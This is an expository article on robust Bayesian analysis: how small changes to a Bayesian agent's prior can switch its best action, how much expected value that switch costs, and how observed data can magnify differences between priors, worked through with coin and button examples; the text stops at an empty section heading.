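# How Sensitive a Bayesian Agent's Actions Are to Small Changes in Its Prior

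## The agent, its prior and what counts as a small change

A Bayesian agent is an idealized decision-maker that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world, revises them by a fixed rule as data come in, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. The theory puts few constraints on the prior, so two agents can reason correctly, see the same data and want the same things, yet still disagree because they started from different priors. Agents with almost identical priors sometimes act almost alike, but a minute difference between their priors can also lead them to do opposite things.

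Statisticians have worried about this since at least the 1960s. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage set out conditions under which the data dominate the prior, so that its exact form hardly matters, as Stanca (2023) recounts in *Robust Bayesian Choice*. The field that followed goes by the name of robust Bayesian analysis, and Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The prior is only one of those inputs, but it is the one people most distrust. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes it as the weakest link in the logic, or at least the link that people perceive as weakest, while granting that errors in the model of how the data arise typically do more harm. (Statisticians have other tools for those errors, such as model selection.)

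Economists came to the question by studying whether people who begin with different opinions and watch the same events end up agreeing, and whether someone who can learn only by taking actions that sacrifice some reward will ever learn enough. The question also arises in the theory of universal agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, whose prior covers every computable environment and depends on a choice of programming language that seems arbitrary.

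### From prior to action

Take a coin about which an agent has three hypotheses: the coin is fair, it lands heads 60% of the time, or it has two heads. The prior gives these 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Each hypothesis also implies a probability for any data the agent might see, and this probability is the hypothesis's likelihood. For a single toss that comes up heads, the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Once the agent has seen the toss, it applies Bayes' rule:

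P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d the data. P(h) is the prior probability, P(d | h) the likelihood, and P(h | d) the posterior, meaning the probability of the hypothesis after updating. The denominator P(d) is the evidence, in a technical sense of that word: the probability that the prior as a whole gave to the data that came up. To get it, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior probability and adds up the results:

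P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h), summed over all hypotheses h

The total probability of seeing one head is 0.25 + 0.2994 + 0.001 = 0.5504. Dividing each term by that total gives a posterior of about 0.454 for the fair coin, 0.544 for the biased one and 0.002 for the coin with two heads.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the agent observes. An agent that gave the two-headed coin a prior of zero would still rule it out after a thousand heads in a row.

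To choose an action, the agent needs to know how good each action would be if each hypothesis were true. Write V(a, h) for the value of action a under hypothesis h. The expected value of the action is then

V(a) = Σ P(h | d) × V(a, h), summed over all hypotheses h

and the agent takes the action for which this number is largest. Before any data the prior P(h) stands in for the posterior. Suppose someone offers the agent, before the first toss, either 0.5 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The ticket has an expected value of 0.5504, so the agent takes the ticket.

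The same rule covers an agent that acts many times. Its hypotheses are then environments, each specifying how observations and rewards follow from actions. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected total reward under the agent's own beliefs, so it can still do badly in the actual world, and an agent with a different prior may rate it poorly.

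### Two measures of a change in the prior

Whether a change of prior is small depends on the measure. One standard choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, gives it in two equivalent forms, which for a list of separate hypotheses are

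TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no hypothesis in common. If values lie between 0 and 1, replacing P by Q changes the expected value of any fixed action by at most TV(P, Q). *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) treats this link to expected utility as perhaps the measure's most important advantage.

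The simplest way to produce a change that is small in total variation is ε-contamination. Keep most of the old prior P and mix in a little of some other distribution Q:

P′ = (1 − ε) P + ε Q

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, interpret ε as the amount of error one thinks possible in the original prior. The total variation distance between P and P′ is ε times the distance between P and Q, so it never exceeds ε. In an example from Cozman (2013), *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions*, a mechanic gives probability 0.75 to a car's battery being old and allows a generous contamination of 0.2. The probability can then lie anywhere between 0.6 (if all of the contamination goes to "new") and 0.8 (if all of it goes to "old").

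The other measure is the smallest number c such that no hypothesis's weight differs between the two priors by more than a factor of c. If c is 1, the priors are identical, and if c is 1.1, every weight agrees to within about 10%. This is a special case of what statisticians now call the density ratio class, which comes from DeRobertis and Hartigan's *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (1981). The general version sets a lower and an upper bound on each hypothesis's weight and includes every prior whose weights, before they are scaled to add up to one, fit between the bounds.

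The coin shows how far the two measures can come apart. The table compares the original prior with three alternatives.

| Prior | Fair | 60% heads | Two heads | Total variation distance from original | Largest factor c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| Two heads made rarer | 0.5 | 0.49999 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 100 |
| Two heads ruled out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | unbounded |
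| Fair coin favored | 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.11 |

Making the two-headed coin a hundred times less probable changes the prior very little in total variation. Favoring the fair coin moves the prior about fifty times as far by that measure, although no hypothesis's weight changes by much more than a tenth.

If no weight differs by more than a factor of c between two priors, the total variation distance between them is at most (c − 1)/(c + 1), which is just under 0.05 for c = 1.1. However, a small total variation distance does not limit the factor by which an individual weight can differ.

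Which one matters depends on the stakes. A ticket that pays 1 if the coin has two heads is worth 0.001 under the original prior and 0.00001 under the changed one, and few agents would care about the difference. If the ticket pays 100,000, it is worth 100 under the original prior and 1 under the changed one. The total variation bound still holds, but it scales with the range of rewards, so a distance of 0.00099 now allows a gap of 99.

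Another advantage of ratios is that learning preserves them. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, so two agents who agree about the likelihoods multiply their odds by the same number. If their odds differed by a factor of three before the data, they still do afterwards. The density ratio class therefore keeps its form when every prior in it updates on the same data. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, credit Larry Wasserman with proving that no other class keeps its form under both updating and marginalization (summing over the parts of a hypothesis one does not care about).

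Contamination falls between the two measures. With ε = 0.01, it can raise the weight of the two-headed coin from 0.001 to about 0.011, an elevenfold increase, but it can lower that weight by only 1%. Contamination can therefore make an obscure hypothesis much more probable but can never eliminate one, whereas a general change of the same size in total variation can do either.

Neither measure depends on how alike the hypotheses are. Moving half the prior's weight from "60% heads" to "60.1% heads" gives a total variation distance of 0.5, although the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. Sprungk points out that priors over functions are often at the maximum total variation distance from one another, which makes that distance of little practical use for them. Sprungk also gives results for the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far the weight must move.

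### Beliefs, actions, estimated value and actual reward

An agent can also be sensitive in more than one respect, and results about one respect often fail for another.

Sensitivity of beliefs is how far apart the posteriors are when two nearby priors are updated on the same data. Statisticians often study it locally, by contaminating the prior by ε and measuring how fast the posterior changes as ε grows from zero. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) mentions work of this kind by Gustafson and Wasserman, who measured the change in total variation.

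The sensitivity of the action is a separate question. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Fishburn and colleagues (1968) asked how far a decision-maker must move an initial probability estimate before another option becomes the best. The required change can be zero, or there may be no change that is enough. In the coin example, the ticket that pays on heads is worth at least 0.5 under any prior over the three hypotheses, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the certain 0.5, however much its beliefs change.

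When actions come on a continuous scale, a tiny change in belief can move the best action by any amount. Stanca retells an example from Joseph Kadane and David Chuang in which an agent must guess an unknown number and its penalty is the square of its error. Its best guess is therefore the mean of its beliefs. If that mean is 0, moving 1% of the probability to 10,000 changes the best guess to 100. Moving only 0.1%, but to 1,000,000, changes it to 1,000. Each further tenfold cut in the probability moved can make the jump in the guess ten times larger, if the probability moves to a number 100 times as large.

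An agent may change its action and lose almost nothing by it, which is why the value lost by the agent's own estimate needs separate treatment. Let a be the best action under P and a′ the best action under a nearby prior P′. An agent with prior P that took a′ would expect to lose

V_P(a) − V_P(a′)

where V_P is the expected value under P. This number is never negative, because a is best under P. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, study essentially this quantity with the roles swapped. They keep the decision that was best under the original prior, judge it by a slightly different one, and require that its shortfall from the best available decision vanish as the priors converge. They call a decision problem that passes this test strongly stable.

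The guessing problem fails such tests because its penalty has no upper limit. Kadane and Chuang (1978) showed in *Stable Decision Problems* that, whatever the agent believes, squared error over the whole number line is unstable, while any bounded loss is stable if it varies continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions. Stanca distinguishes continuity of the value from continuity of the best action and finds that the second is the stronger requirement. For example, when an investor divides money between a safe and a risky asset with bounded returns, the value changes continuously with the investor's beliefs, but the best division can still jump if more than one was optimal initially.

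That leaves the reward lost in the actual world. If h* is the true hypothesis, it is

V(a, h*) − V(a′, h*)

Once the two actions are fixed, this expression does not depend on any prior. It can be negative, since the agent with the altered prior may get lucky. It can also be far larger than the loss either agent expected, because expected values average over hypotheses, while the actual loss depends only on the true world. The true world may even be missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) calls such problems "D-open", meaning that the true model lies outside what the decision-maker knows. V(a, h*) still has a definite value in that case, but it appears nowhere in the agent's calculations.

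### The button

A small decision problem illustrates all four. An agent can press a button and has two hypotheses, that the world is safe and that it is unsafe. Pressing the button gives a reward of +1 if the world is safe and −99 if it is unsafe. Not pressing gives 0 either way. No later action can undo a press or recover the loss. The rewards are not rescaled, so they span a range of 100 instead of the usual 1.

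Two agents, A and B, face the same button. They agree on the rewards and on how probable any observation is in each kind of world. Agent A gives the unsafe world a prior probability of 0.9%, and agent B gives it 1.1%. The total variation distance between their priors is 0.002, and B's prior is A's with a contamination of about 0.2%, all of it on the unsafe world. The priors are also close in ratio, since B's weight on the unsafe world is about 1.22 times A's and their weights on the safe world are nearly identical.

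## Why a small change in belief can switch the best action

Write p for the probability that an agent gives to the unsafe world. Pressing the button then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

and not pressing is worth 0 whatever p is. Agent A, at 0.9%, expects +0.1 from pressing, so it presses. Agent B, at 1.1%, expects −0.1 and leaves the button alone. The two actions tie at exactly 1%.

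The beliefs at which two actions tie for best form a decision boundary. As p rises across this boundary from 0.9% to 1.1%, the expected value of pressing the button falls at the same steady rate as everywhere else. But the agent must either press the button or not, so its action switches all at once.

The boundary depends only on the stakes. If pressing gains g in the safe world and loses l in the unsafe one, pressing is the better choice when the probability of the unsafe world is below g/(g + l), which here is 1/100. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the same kind of problem in terms of costs. An agent with belief q and threshold c acts if q is above c, and the expected cost of its best choice is the smaller of q(1 − c) and (1 − q)c. The button problem fits this form if q is the probability of the unsafe world, c is 0.01 and the costs are multiplied by 100. The first cost is then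 that of pressing and the second that of not pressing. Plotted against q, the two costs are straight lines that cross at the threshold, so the smaller cost has a corner there but no jump.

The same picture holds for any number of hypotheses, because expected value is linear in belief. If a prior is a half-and-half mixture of two others, an action's expected value under it is halfway between its values under those two, so an action that is best under both is also best under the mixture. Each action is therefore best in a region of beliefs with flat sides and no dents. With three hypotheses, the possible priors form a triangle, which straight lines cut into pieces, one for each action. Some of these pieces are tiny. In the coin example, the certain 0.5 is best only at the corner where the coin is surely fair, and it ties with the ticket there.

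A small change in the prior can switch the best action only if the prior is close to the boundary of the region where that action is best. The distance to that boundary depends on both the prior and the rewards.

### What the agent expects to lose by switching

Suppose that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that two priors P and Q are a distance d apart in total variation. Let π_P be the policy that is best under P, and π_Q the policy that is best under Q. For any fixed policy, replacing one prior by the other changes the expected value by at most d. So

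V_P(π_Q) ≥ V_Q(π_Q) − d ≥ V_Q(π_P) − d ≥ V_P(π_P) − 2d

The first and last steps keep the policy and swap the prior, and each adds at most d to the loss. The middle step holds because π_Q is the best policy under Q. So an agent with prior P that followed π_Q would expect to lose at most 2d.

A small change in belief can switch the best action to its opposite while the estimated value of the best action barely changes. This stability in value is the theory's main reassurance. It holds for any number of hypotheses, even if the best policies before and after the change are completely different.

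The factor of 2 is the best possible, as shown by a bet that pays 1 for naming the true one of two hypotheses. If Q gives each hypothesis a probability of almost exactly ½ and P gives the first ½ + d, an agent with prior P expects ½ + d from naming the first and ½ − d from naming the second, a difference of 2d.

For the button, d is 0.002 and the rewards span a range of 100, so the upper bound on the expected loss is 0.4. The actual expected loss is 0.1, both for A if it leaves the button alone and for B if it presses it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* mentions a distinction between "decision robustness" and "loss robustness", and the button example has loss robustness but not decision robustness.

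A version of this result exists in control theory for controllers that steer a system using only noisy measurements. In *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) study a controller whose prior over the system's starting state may be wrong. For a single decision, they prove that the lowest achievable expected cost changes by at most 2d times the largest possible cost.

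The proof also shows why the bound still holds when agents can take measurements. If two agents agree on how probable each measurement is in each state, their joint distributions over states and measurements are exactly as far apart as their priors were. The bound therefore covers policies that depend on data, as long as the agent evaluates them before seeing the data. After the agents see particular data, their posteriors can be much further apart than d.

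When the actions lie on a continuous scale, the expected loss is often far below 2d. Suppose an agent must guess a number between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the square of its error. Contaminating its prior by ε moves its best guess by at most ε, and the expected loss is the square of that movement. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.0001, compared with 0.02 under the general bound.

Psychologists ran into this effect when they paid subjects in perception experiments for good answers, expecting the rewards to encourage careful responses. According to v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, the payoffs gave subjects little guidance because fairly large changes in a response, or in the cutoff that produces it, hardly alter its expected value. For example, a subject might believe that an event has a probability of 0.6 but report 0.7. Under a quadratic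 scoring rule, where the penalty is the squared gap between the report and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), this raises the expected penalty by 0.01. V. Winterfeldt and Edwards call the effect "flat maxima" and remark that people had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". Flat maxima make it hard for an experimenter to control a subject's answers, but they also mean that an agent unsure of its prior loses little expected value if the prior is slightly wrong.

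### What the agent can lose in one world

The 2d bound limits an average over worlds. To see what it implies for a single world h, let R(π, h) be the regret of policy π there, meaning how much less it earns than the best policy for that world. Regret is never negative. Averaging the regret of π_P over the worlds in P gives the Bayes regret, which is what the agent expects to lose through not knowing which world it is in. For π_Q the same average is at most the Bayes regret plus 2d. A world of prior weight w contributes w × R(π_Q, h) to that average, and no other world's contribution is negative, so

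R(π_Q, h) ≤ (Bayes regret + 2d) / w

This bound is informative for a world with a large weight. For example, consider B's refusal to press in the safe world, using A's prior to compute the bound. A's Bayes regret is 0.009 × 99 = 0.891, and 2d is 0.4 in the button's units. Dividing their sum by 0.991, A's weight on the safe world, gives a bound of about 1.3. B actually forgoes 1 in that world, so the bound is close.

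The bound is useless for the unsafe world because it exceeds the whole range of rewards. Under B's prior, the Bayes regret is 0.989, so the bound on the regret from A's press is (0.989 + 0.4)/0.011, or about 126, while A actually loses 99.

Bringing the priors closer together would not help. Even with d = 0, A's prior limits the regret of A's policy in the unsafe world only to 0.891/0.009 = 99, and A loses exactly that. A had judged a 99.1% chance of gaining 1 to be worth a 0.9% chance of losing 99, and the two agents disagreed only slightly about whether this was a good trade. In the unsafe world, the resulting gap between them is 990 times what either expected to lose by switching, and A cannot close it by learning more later because the press is irreversible.

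The bound weakens as a world's weight shrinks. For a world of weight one in a million, it gives no information unless the Bayes regret and 2d total less than one in a million. A prior spread over very many hypotheses gives most of them weights too small for the bound to be informative.

### Stable decision problems

The 2d bound also assumes that values have a limited range and that total variation is the right way to measure the change. Kadane and Chuang's theory of stable decision problems needs neither assumption. It starts from the premise that people who write down a prior and a loss function intend both only as approximations, and hope that their errors will not lead to much worse decisions.

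The definition uses two sequences of priors that converge to the same limit, one for the agent's true opinion and one for the opinion it writes down. At each step the agent takes a decision that is within ε of the best under the written opinion. The excess loss is how much worse this decision is than the best available, measured under the true opinion. The problem is strongly stable if the excess loss goes to zero as the priors converge and ε shrinks to zero, whichever near-best decisions the agent picks. It is weakly stable if this happens only for some particular choice of decisions, which Kadane and Chuang call the stabilizing decision, and unstable otherwise. They also show that these classifications stay the same when the written loss function differs from the true one, provided that the two converge uniformly.

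Convergence here means convergence in distribution. Unlike convergence in total variation, it treats moving probability between neighboring hypotheses as a small change. Kadane and Chuang's theorem that bounded losses are strongly stable therefore needs a continuity condition. Hypotheses that are close enough together must give similar losses, and the same threshold for "close enough" must work for every decision.

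The proof sets aside two tails of the line of hypotheses, which contribute little to expected loss because they hold very little probability and the loss is bounded. It cuts the rest of the line into finitely many short intervals, so that the loss from any one decision is nearly constant within each. The decision's expected loss is then close to a finite sum of interval probabilities multiplied by losses. As the priors converge, so do these probabilities, and the expected losses of all decisions converge together. The rest of the argument is similar to the derivation of 2d.

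Without continuity the conclusion can fail. Suppose an agent must declare whether a quantity is above a legal limit and loses 1 for a wrong answer. Its stated prior puts all the weight just below the limit, while its true opinion puts all the weight just above. However close the two opinions come to the limit, the agent gives the wrong answer and loses 1. Under Kadane and Chuang's condition for such two-way choices, trouble arises only if the limiting prior puts enough probability exactly at the legal limit to tip the decision. A prior that is continuous there makes the problem strongly stable.

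Observations can introduce a jump of this kind even if the loss is smooth. In an example from Kara and Yüksel, an agent must guess a number under squared error, using an instrument that shows only whether the number is below ½. If the prior is split equally between 1 and a number just under ½, the reading is enough to identify the number, and the expected loss is 0. If the prior is split equally between 1 and ½, the reading is always the same, so the best guess is ¾ and the expected loss is 1/16. The expected loss therefore stays at 0 as the lower number approaches ½, then jumps to 1/16 when it gets there. An agent that prepared for the first prior and faced the second would guess 1 every time and have an expected loss of 1/8, twice the minimum. The jump disappears if the loss is bounded and continuous and the probabilities of the instrument's readings change smoothly with the state, as they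 do when the noise has a bell-shaped distribution.

Total variation avoids this problem for errors in the prior, but not for errors in how the state changes over time. The survey *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reports that convergence of the transition probabilities in total variation is not generally enough for robustness.

Unbounded losses fail for another reason, familiar from the guessing problem under squared error: a tiny probability can carry an unlimited loss. To prove instability for every prior with finite variance, Kadane and Chuang move a fraction 1/n of the probability to the number n. The best guess shifts by about 1 however large n is, so an agent that keeps its old guess always has an excess loss of about 1. (The same difficulty affects unbounded utilities under universal priors.)

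An example from Kara and Yüksel is the reverse of the button example. Their priors put almost all the weight near 0 and split a total of about 1/n between two points roughly √n away, one on each side. By symmetry, the best guess is always 0, so the action never changes. But the expected penalty stays at about 1 for every n, even though it would be 0 if the number were certain to be 0.

Kadane and Chuang's boundedness condition is sufficient for strong stability but not necessary. Squared error becomes strongly stable when the unknown number is restricted to a closed, bounded interval. Absolute error has no upper limit, yet it is strongly stable over the whole real line, provided the expected error is finite. The best guess under absolute error is the median, and putting a small probability on a distant value cannot move the median out to that value.

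Small changes to the loss can undo this. Suppose the penalty for guessing too low equals the error, while the penalty for guessing too high stops growing at 1. If an agent moves a fraction 1/n of its prior weight to a point 2n above its guess, that point alone adds 2 to the expected loss of keeping that guess. Guessing the remote point instead has an expected loss of at most 1, so the best guess jumps.

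Later work turned these examples into a general test. Kadane and Srinivasan restate a theorem by Salinetti (1994) for the case where the agent keeps the decision that was best under its original prior. Under a mild regularity condition, the problem is strongly stable exactly when some near-best decisions stay within a bounded region as the prior approaches the original one.

Kadane and Srinivasan also consider data, and a squared-error problem that is unstable before any data can become stable after one measurement. Their results assume that the loss multiplied by the likelihood is bounded, which they regard as normal in statistics. A measurement with bell-shaped noise meets this assumption because the likelihood of remote hypotheses falls faster than the squared penalty grows. For smooth convex losses that pass the test, they also show that the best decision has a derivative with respect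 to contamination. They propose the largest size of this derivative, over all directions of contamination, as an index of sensitivity. The button problem has only two actions, so its best action has no such derivative at the boundary.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

For a choice among separate actions, one can instead ask how far the prior must move before the best action changes. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Fishburn and colleagues gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest such move. In *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, Pierce and Folks (1969) looked for the nearest prior at which changing the decision would improve the expected result by a fixed amount. Under any nearer prior, the original decision is within that amount of the best. If the amount is 1, A's decision to press stays within that limit until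 the probability of the unsafe world reaches 2%, twice the probability at which the best action switches.

Jansen and Schollmeyer (2026), in *Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations*, define two such distances for problems with finitely many actions and hypotheses. The robustness radius of a Bayes-optimal action is the largest perturbation of the prior under which it stays optimal. The contamination need of any other action is the smallest perturbation that can make it Bayes-optimal. They compute both by combining bisection with linear programs, which maximize or minimize a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.

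Because expected value is linear in belief, linear programming can check whether the radius is at least a given contamination size ε. Linear inequalities describe the set of priors that a contamination of size ε can produce, and the difference in expected value between two actions is a linear function on that set. For each alternative action, one linear program finds the prior in the set that most favors the alternative over the chosen action. If the chosen action's expected value is at least as high as the alternative's in every case, the radius is at least ε.

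Calculating the contamination need involves finding a single prior in the set under which the action does at least as well as every alternative, which is a linear feasibility problem. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) solves problems of this type to find which options are best under at least one prior in a set.

Bisection then finds the critical ε. A larger ε only adds priors to the set, so an action that fails at one ε also fails at every larger one, and an action that is optimal under some prior in the set remains optimal under that prior as ε grows. For A, a contamination of 0.00125 can raise the unsafe world's probability to about 1.02%, which is past the boundary, but half that contamination can raise it only to about 0.96%. The critical ε therefore lies between 0.000625 and 0.00125, and ten more halvings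 narrow this range to less than a millionth.

The button is simple enough to solve directly. The worst contamination puts all its weight on the unsafe world, so A's radius is the ε for which

(1 − ε) × 0.009 + ε = 0.01

This gives ε = 0.001/0.991, or about 0.00101. The contamination that turns A's prior into B's is twice as large. Because there are only two actions, the contamination needed for A not to press is also 0.00101.

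The same calculation for B gives a very different answer.

| Agent | Probability of unsafe world | Best action | Total variation distance to boundary | Contamination needed to reach boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9% | Press | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| B | 1.1% | Do not press | 0.001 | 0.0909 |

The two agents are equally close to the boundary in total variation, but under contamination B's decision is about 90 times as robust as A's. This is because a given amount of contamination can raise the probability of a rare hypothesis far more than it can lower it. B would press only after giving about 9% weight to a prior that is certain of the safe world. Anyone who reports a robustness radius therefore also has to state the kind of perturbation.

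Jansen and Schollmeyer then weigh each action's stability against the cost of choosing it. A parameter sets the weight of each consideration. As it varies, the selected action changes along what they call a selection path, driven by stability in some stretches and by cost in others. They apply the method to six portfolio strategies, using historical returns of exchange-traded funds and treating the future economic regime as uncertain. They compute the strategies' radius and contamination profiles under several sets of beliefs. They conclude that selecting by robustness refines ordinary expected utility because it accounts for the possibility that the prior is wrong. This doesn't imply that the more stable strategies earn more.

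A radius also doesn't measure how much the agent could lose by choosing the wrong action. Suppose a second button pays +1 in a safe world and −1 in an unsafe one. Its boundary is at 50%, so an agent at 49.9% is as far from it in total variation as A is from 1%. If the world is unsafe, that agent loses 1 by pressing its button, whereas A loses 99.

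## How observing data can magnify a difference between priors

Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, while a second gives probability 0.9999 to the coin being fair and 0.0001 to it having two heads. The total variation distance between their priors is 0.0001, so before any tosses they value a small bet on the coin almost identically. Then the coin lands heads twenty times in a row. The first agent still thinks it is fair, but the second is now about 99% sure that it has two heads. If someone sells a ticket for 0.25 that pays 1 when the next toss lands tails, the first agent values the ticket at 0.5 and buys it, while the second values it at about 0.005 and refuses.

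This doesn't contradict the 2d bound on expected loss, which covers policies that an agent evaluates before it sees the data.

### The posterior under a contaminated prior

The 99% comes from applying Bayes' rule to a contaminated prior P′ = (1 − ε) P + ε Q. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, which gives (1 − ε) P(d | h) P(h) + ε P(d | h) Q(h). Since P(d | h) P(h) equals P(d) P(h | d), and likewise for Q, dividing by the total evidence gives

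P′(h | d) = (1 − λ) P(h | d) + λ Q(h | d)

λ = ε Q(d) / ((1 − ε) P(d) + ε Q(d))

The result is again a mixture, and each part is the posterior that an agent would have reached by starting from that part alone. Only the mixing weight has changed, from ε to λ. In terms of odds,

λ / (1 − λ) = ε / (1 − ε) × Q(d) / P(d)

so the odds on the contamination grow by the factor by which it predicted the data better than the base prior did. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row with a probability of about one in a million, and a two-headed coin does so with certainty. The weight λ is then about 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.000001), or 0.99. It passes one half at the fourteenth head.

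Someone who doesn't know which contamination to worry about can look at all of them. Berger and Berliner studied the range of posterior probabilities that an event A can have when the contamination may be any distribution, and Sprungk reproduces exact formulas for this range from the earlier literature. The highest value comes from putting the whole contamination on the hypothesis in A that makes the data most probable. If L is the likelihood of that hypothesis,

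highest P′(A | d) = ((1 − ε) P(d) P(A | d) + ε L) / ((1 − ε) P(d) + ε L)

The value is lowest when all the contamination goes to the best-fitting hypothesis outside A. The table applies this to the probability that the coin has two heads, with a contamination of 0.01 and prior weights of 0.5 on a fair coin, 0.499 on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.001 on a two-headed coin.

| Heads in a row | Lowest | Original prior | Highest |
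| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.099% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.78% | 1.80% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 21.9% | 22.2% | 76.0% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The range grows from 1 percentage point to 54 and then shrinks to less than 2. It shrinks because contamination can't eliminate a hypothesis, so every prior in the set keeps some weight on the two-headed coin.

Berger and Berliner spend more of their paper on picking a single prior from the set, the one under which the data were most probable. If any contamination is allowed, this prior puts all of the contamination on the best-fitting hypothesis. After a run of heads, this gives the last column of the table. They also consider narrower sets, such as one that allows only contaminations that leave the prior with a single peak. This rules out a spike far from where the original prior has its weight.

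### Bounds that depend on the evidence

For any two priors P and Q, let L now be the largest likelihood that any hypothesis gives the data. Then

TV(P(· | d), Q(· | d)) ≤ L × TV(P, Q) / P(d)

L is at most 1 for ordinary probabilities, so the distance between the posteriors is at most the distance between the priors divided by the evidence, P(d). This bound is from Wang and Gorodetsky's *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (2025). For likelihoods of at most 1, Sprungk proved a bound twice as large, with the constant 2/P(d).

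The proof is short. Let A be the event whose posterior probability under P exceeds that under Q by the most. This excess is the sum, over the hypotheses in A, of

P(d | h) × (P(h)/P(d) − Q(h)/Q(d))

If P(d) is at least as large as Q(d), replacing Q(d) by P(d) can only increase the sum. The result is the sum of P(d | h) × (P(h) − Q(h)), divided by P(d), which is at most L × TV(P, Q)/P(d). If P(d) is smaller than Q(d), the same argument works for the hypotheses outside A, with P and Q swapped in the difference.

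Either prior can be P, so we can divide by the larger evidence. In the opening example, the second agent's evidence is about 0.000101, so the bound is 0.0001/0.000101, or 0.99, which is exactly the distance between the two posteriors. With Sprungk's constant the bound is 1.98, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

How much the data can magnify a difference between priors depends on how much more probable the data are under the best-fitting hypothesis than under the prior as a whole, so a small P(d) isn't enough. For example, any particular record of a hundred tosses of a fair coin is extremely improbable. But if half the tosses are heads, no other hypothesis about the coin's bias fits the record better. For an agent who is certain that the coin is fair, L therefore equals P(d), and the bound doesn't exceed the prior distance.

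Similar bounds hold for other distances. For the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, Sprungk's constant is 2 divided by the smaller evidence, and Wang and Gorodetsky improve it to 2√(L/P(d)). Their constant for the Wasserstein distance also divides by the evidence, and it is larger when the likelihood changes more steeply between neighboring hypotheses.

Sprungk recounts a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about very small changes to a prior with no weight on any single point. If the likelihoods are scaled so that the largest is 1, the greatest rate at which the posterior changes with the prior is exactly 1/P(d). This rate therefore rises as the evidence, P(d), shrinks, whereas an upper bound shows only that it can.

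Sprungk also constructs an example by starting with a prior spread over a continuous range and cutting out a small interval around the true value that holds less than ε of the weight. The total variation distance between the old prior and the new one is at most about ε. As data accumulate, the original posterior normally concentrates on the true value and the new one on some value outside the gap, so the distance between the posteriors approaches 1. The same effect occurs with the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike total variation, accounts for how close the two values are. If an interval around the true value holds 1% of the weight, moving all of that weight to the interval's edge changes the prior by at most 2% of the interval's radius, while the posteriors end up one radius apart, a magnification of at least 50.

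Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, looked for bounds from below. Write l for the smallest likelihood that any hypothesis gives the data. They prove that

TV(P(· | d), Q(· | d)) ≥ (l / P(d)) × | TV(P, Q) − |Q(d) − P(d)| / (2 Q(d)) |

and conclude that sensitivity not only can rise as the evidence shrinks but in general will.

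In the button example, this bound does prove that the distance grows. Suppose A and B, who give the unsafe world probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1%, first look at a warning light. The light is always on in the unsafe world and on 1% of the time in the safe one. If it is on, A's probability for the unsafe world rises to 47.6% and B's to 52.7%, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.051. The lower bound on the new distance is 0.024, twelve times the prior distance, and the upper bound is 0.096.

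In other cases the lower bound is weaker than Cvetković and Lie's conclusion suggests. When the evidence P(d) is the same under both priors, the bound reduces to l × TV(P, Q)/P(d). The evidence is an average of likelihoods and can't be smaller than l, so the bound guarantees only that some of the difference remains. Data can even remove a difference completely. In one of Cvetković and Lie's examples, one prior is uniform between −2 and 1 and another is uniform between −1 and 2, so the distance between them is 1/3. If the data rule out everything outside the interval from −1 to 1 and fit every value within it equally well, the posteriors are identical.

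A larger difference in belief also need not lead to a larger difference in action. With the light on, neither A nor B presses the button, because both put the probability that the world is unsafe far above the 1% boundary. With the light off, both know that the world is safe and press it. So although they would have chosen differently before looking, they choose the same action whatever they see. In general, A and B still choose differently after an observation only if it is between about 0.91 and 1.11 times as probable in the unsafe world as in the safe one, which makes it very weak evidence.

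### Errors that pass from one update to the next

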